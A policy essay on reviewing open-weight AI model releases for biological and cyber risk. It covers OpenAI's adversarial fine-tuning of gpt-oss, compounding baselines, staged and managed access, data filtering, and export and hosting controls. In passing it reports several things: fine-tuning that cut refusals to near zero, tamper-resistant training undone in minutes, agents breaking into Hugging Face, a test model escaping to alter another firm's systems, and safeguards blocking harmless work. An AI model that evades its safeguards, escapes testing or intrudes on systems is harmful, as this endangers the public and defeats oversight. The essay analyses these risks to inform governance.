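The researchers first defined a specific attacker, as the six-step method requires. The attacker has technical skill, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its abilities. They then trained it on biology and web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges.

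OpenAI used other models as the baseline for existing risk. These were a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity.

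OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers therefore concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was openly available, but would not significantly advance it.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated the baseline and overstated what gpt-oss added, which makes this conclusion safer. But a more thorough attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss, because the researchers' training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

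Measured against the six steps, the assessment is strong on the threat, the comparison with other models and the uncertainties, but weak on existing and future defences. It treats test scores as the only thing that determines marginal risk, so it does not estimate how often controls on synthetic DNA, for example, would stop an attacker whom the model had helped. The paper calls for better ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning and for investment in society's resilience, but does not work out how much either would achieve.

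OpenAI also assessed its own release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model did not reach the High level even after fine-tuning. Outside experts commented on the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside reviewers and published its own account (METR, 2025). It had made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. The company accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published, and OpenAI asked it to remove one passage about an earlier draft. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and nobody asked it to consider a better-funded actor, such as a biology start-up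 that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result.

OpenAI also did not show the reviewers its internal thresholds for the High level or the reasoning behind them, though it told METR that it had set the thresholds in advance. Outsiders could therefore check how the company had tested the model, but not whether it had applied its own standard. This is better than the GPT-2 release in 2019, when the company had no comparable test to show, but it falls well short of the review that pathogen projects now get from an independent body.

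The method has held up better than the finding, which is of little use for judging a release in December 2026 because all the models in the comparison are now well over a year old. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at the same pace. Public biology tests of this year's open-weight models with the same kind of hostile fine-tuning are hard to find.

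### When the baseline keeps rising

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk is a flawed basis for decisions, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose reviewers allow any release that raises the risk by less than 10%. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each model raises the risk by 5% from the level left by the last. All ten would pass, but together they would raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If the reviewers had measured the total increase since before the first release, they would have stopped the second model, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

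Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump in risk from any one of them. The baseline can also move quickly, as it did during their own project. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through. It cited the abilities of these newer models as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

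However, withholding a model does little when an equally capable one is already public. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2 instead, while researchers and companies that wanted an American open model would have gone without one. Measuring the risk against a fixed baseline would not have changed either result.

However, this reply depends on the models really being equal. A model with the same test scores may be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or less likely to produce made-up facts, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such differences. In the invented example, no model is equal to the one before, because each developer adds something new. Each developer can also correctly say that its addition is small.

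Reviewers also could not enforce a 10% limit in practice. The results of the best available laboratory trial were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of more than 100%, so a trial like it could not detect a rise of 5%. Test scores are more precise, but nobody knows how many points on a biology test correspond to a given increase in the risk of an attack.

Triggering review at a fixed level of ability avoids this difficulty, because a model that reaches the level gets full scrutiny however little it adds to the one before. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows for this, since the baseline doesn't have to be the present situation. Reviewers can then compare the model with those already public to judge whether withholding it would achieve anything. The release worth stopping is that of the first open model to reach the level. Once an equally dangerous model is available,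 refusing a release is mostly symbolic, and the money and attention should go to defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

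## Choosing release conditions and enforcing them

A reviewer who finds that a release would add real risk still has to decide what to allow. In pathogen research, that decision is rarely final, because reviewers can revisit it while the work goes on. The developer of a closed model can similarly monitor use, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

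Published papers, like released weights, can't be withdrawn from circulation, yet both H5N1 papers were eventually published. This favours openness, since science has long accepted that publication is permanent. But a paper contains a fixed set of facts, and its readers have to understand them. A model can explain those facts to someone who doesn't, answer follow-up questions and be fine-tuned on new material. The H5N1 dispute also took place before publication, while a decision could still make a difference, which favours review.

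Comparing weights to an escaped pathogen exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a virus spreads by itself, while weights do nothing until someone runs them, and an attacker would still have to make the weapon. The comparison also understates the danger, because outbreaks can end, while weights can be copied perfectly and kept indefinitely. A model that can help someone re-create a virus today will still be able to in ten years, even if newer models are more capable.

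Because an open-weight release cannot be undone, checking models beforehand and asking for more evidence than a closed model would need are justified. Most models could do little harm in anyone's hands, so irreversibility is not a good reason to refuse most releases.

### From full release to refusal

Full release should be the default for any model below the danger level. Companies can adapt the model and keep their data on their own machines, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

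For more dangerous models, governance researchers have long sought options between full release and none. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some future models would be too risky to release openly, and that developers could achieve many of the aims of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of release. Developers would make a model more open as they demonstrated its safety, and would publish its weights only with credible evidence that they could manage the risks. The report acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but does not treat this as proof of safety.

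This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as pathogen policy does. The standard is demanding because the developer cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove and has to show that the model itself lacks the dangerous ability.

Filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data, so that the model never learns it, is the most promising way to do that. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that users can undo current tamper-resistant training within minutes, using a few dozen examples. Working with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the institute found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. The filtered models lost little general performance. Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful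 abilities while preserving useful ones.

Filtering makes it harder to restore an ability, but someone who has the missing material can still train the model on it, as happened to Evo within a month of its release. Filters also make mistakes when they sort through much of the web. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, but outsiders do not know the details of their current methods or how well they work. A review could require developers to show what they removed and how the model performs after someone tries to put that material back.

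Staged release gives reviewers evidence about real use before the developer publishes the weights, which can't be undone. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. In between, British and American government testers examined the model's hacking abilities and published their results, although neither government had the authority to delay a Chinese company's release. Eleven days is enough for a short test, but probably not for patterns of misuse to emerge. A careful attacker would also wait for the weights, because the developer can monitor how people use the hosted version.

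Under managed access, vetted users can use a model or dataset without the developer publishing it. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a paper for the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes several versions. Some biology companies offer design tools through websites while keeping the weights and data private. OpenAI gave selected partners, including Moderna, access to a life-science model, GPT-Rosalind. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted cybersecurity partners, but reports of unauthorised access appeared within days.

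Managed access is the best choice for a model that is dangerous and valuable, because the developer can cut off a user or correct a mistake. But it hinders science, because vetting tends to favour established institutions and researchers cannot inspect or keep a model they only reach through a website. Teran also notes that safeguards often block harmless biology work, and that outsiders learn less about what the technology can do when tools are closed.

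A reviewer could also refuse to let the developer publish the weights. The developer could still sell access to the model, so a refusal mostly hurts people who need to modify it or run it privately. Reviewers should decide in advance which test results lead to which option. Experts told Teran that the field has produced many tests without first agreeing how much risk is tolerable, which leaves officials unable to act on the results.

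### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are closer to pathogen research than chatbots are. A chatbot mostly explains biology, while a design tool produces a candidate protein or genome. A user could ask the design tool for some of the properties that the 2026 pathogen policy lists. University laboratories build many of these tools, so the government could attach conditions to their grants.

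Researchers have already used such models to generate a significantly modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) treats recent work like this as a reason to build several layers of defence before the technology improves.

Most of these tools are already public, so review could apply only to their successors. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) summarises figures from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and was fully open source.

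Many protein designers oppose controls. In March 2024, a group of them published voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They also stated that the benefits of current protein-design tools far outweighed the potential for harm. They have a reasonable case. The same tools help design medicines, and Teran reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses.

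The pledge's weakness is that it relies on screening. Suppliers usually look for sequences that resemble known threats, and Teran notes that AI tools can generate working sequences that don't resemble them. Better design tools could therefore weaken the screening meant to make them safe, unless suppliers learn to screen for what a sequence does.

Some biosecurity researchers would restrict hazardous data instead of the tools. Most biological data would stay open, while vetted scientists would get managed access to the small part that links changes in a pathogen to traits such as transmissibility. This fits the existing system well because new data of this kind comes from laboratory experiments, which institutions already review. The restrictions would also make data filtering harder to undo. But they cannot remove data already public and would do little about a general-purpose model trained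 on textbooks and papers.

### How long a refusal would hold

Refusing a release is useful only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. The best recent estimate of that delay comes from cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks on whole networks, although the institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

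These figures say nothing about biology. The institute tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

Kimi K3 was a further advance for open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks.

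If open models trailed by a similar margin in biology, an American refusal might gain a few months. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws, but it is less useful in biology, where, as Teran points out, vulnerabilities are much harder to patch. DNA suppliers could still use it to update their screening.

Export controls can prolong the delay only if they apply before publication. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule set a threshold of 10^26 training operations and did not cover open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government rescinded the rule within months.

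The Commerce Department had more effect in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes such restrictions, argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open alternatives.

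Export controls on open models would require checking who downloads them, which would end open access. They also do little about misuse at home, according to an analysis in Just Security. Restricting downloads also raises constitutional doubts. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks an outright ban on downloads may be unlawful, and notes that Congress has so far restricted Chinese models only by limiting what the government itself buys. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

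China may also restrict some releases. In July, its Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The strictest option was to bar public release. On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as autonomous malicious software. In the draft, it exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

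Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the outright ban in China's draft controls would cover core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. The ban is much narrower than one on publishing dangerous models, but American policymakers should not assume that Chinese companies will always be free to publish models that American companies withhold.

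### The case for open weights

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that wide access would let large institutions check the power of smaller bad actors. Yann LeCun has long argued that control of AI by a few companies is the greater danger. Meta and more than 200 other organisations, including Google and OpenAI, made a similar case in the July 2026 letter that Microsoft published.

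According to the letter, open weights create competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can avoid depending on one supplier. This is a good argument against restricting open models in general, but a review that stopped only a few dangerous releases would leave most of that competition intact.

The letter also compares open models to open-source software, where many people can find and repair flaws. The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse because an attacker, unlike an ordinary software user, has no reason to switch to a safer version.

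A recent incident illustrates the argument from defence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the work because it involved real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in-house, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

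Managed access for vetted defenders could have solved the first problem only if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack, and the company would still have had to send its data elsewhere. The episode is good evidence that open models help defenders in cybersecurity. A review limited to biological dangers might not have delayed GLM-5.2. Defenders in biology also need more than a model, since they have to test, manufacture and distribute any vaccine it helps them design.

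LeCun's worry about concentrated power applies to the reviewers too. An agency that could block releases in secret might favour large companies or punish critics, and the unpublished US testing framework makes that fear easier to understand. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but they would not satisfy the letter's signatories, who want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For biological weapons, that standard could delay protections until after an attack.

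Meta has become more selective. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and in July 2026 it offered Muse Spark 1.1 only as a closed model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. During testing, version 1.1 had reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a plan to publish the weights should not excuse version 1.2 from the same tests.

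### Enforcement through hosts and cloud companies

MacCarthy wants mandatory safety reviews for every model sold or used in the United States, and a ban on models that fail. The rules would apply equally to foreign and American models, a position he also took in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). He argues that the ban could be enforced because people usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. Some people would still break the law, as they do with guns and copyright, but most companies would avoid a banned model.

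The argument is strongest for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people who want to run K3 will need a cloud company. Sharma notes that K3's licence requires the big hosts to negotiate a separate agreement, so Moonshot already relies on those hosts being easy to identify.

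Smaller models are much harder to control. A university group can run many biological design tools on its own machines, and better training methods keep putting the same abilities into smaller models. Cloud companies may not know which model a customer is running, and they might have to inspect private files to find out, which would remove one of the main reasons for using open weights. The UK AI Security Institute says people can, with some effort, get around existing methods for tracing copies of a model.

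Copyright is also a poor comparison for biological weapons. Copyright law can work despite a good deal of piracy because each illegal copy does limited harm. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophic attack could fail because of one determined group. Taking down the official download would slow a model's spread and keep it out of ordinary products, but the people it is most important to stop would have the strongest reason to look for another copy.

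MacCarthy concedes that the main gap is foreign hosts, which can ignore a US ban. He proposes cooperating with China and making access to the American market depend on passing US safety reviews. The US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026 but have not agreed on a common test for open releases. Until they do, a foreign developer that does not need American customers can publish on a site outside US control.

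Hosts could do more by acting before a model is available. A law could require Hugging Face and similar sites to keep any new model above the compute threshold private until it had passed the short standard test or, failing that, a full review. Developers could then no longer use the most convenient route to millions of users before anyone had checked the model. This would work only if the developer had not already posted the weights elsewhere, so the law would also have to penalise American developers who evaded the requirement that way.
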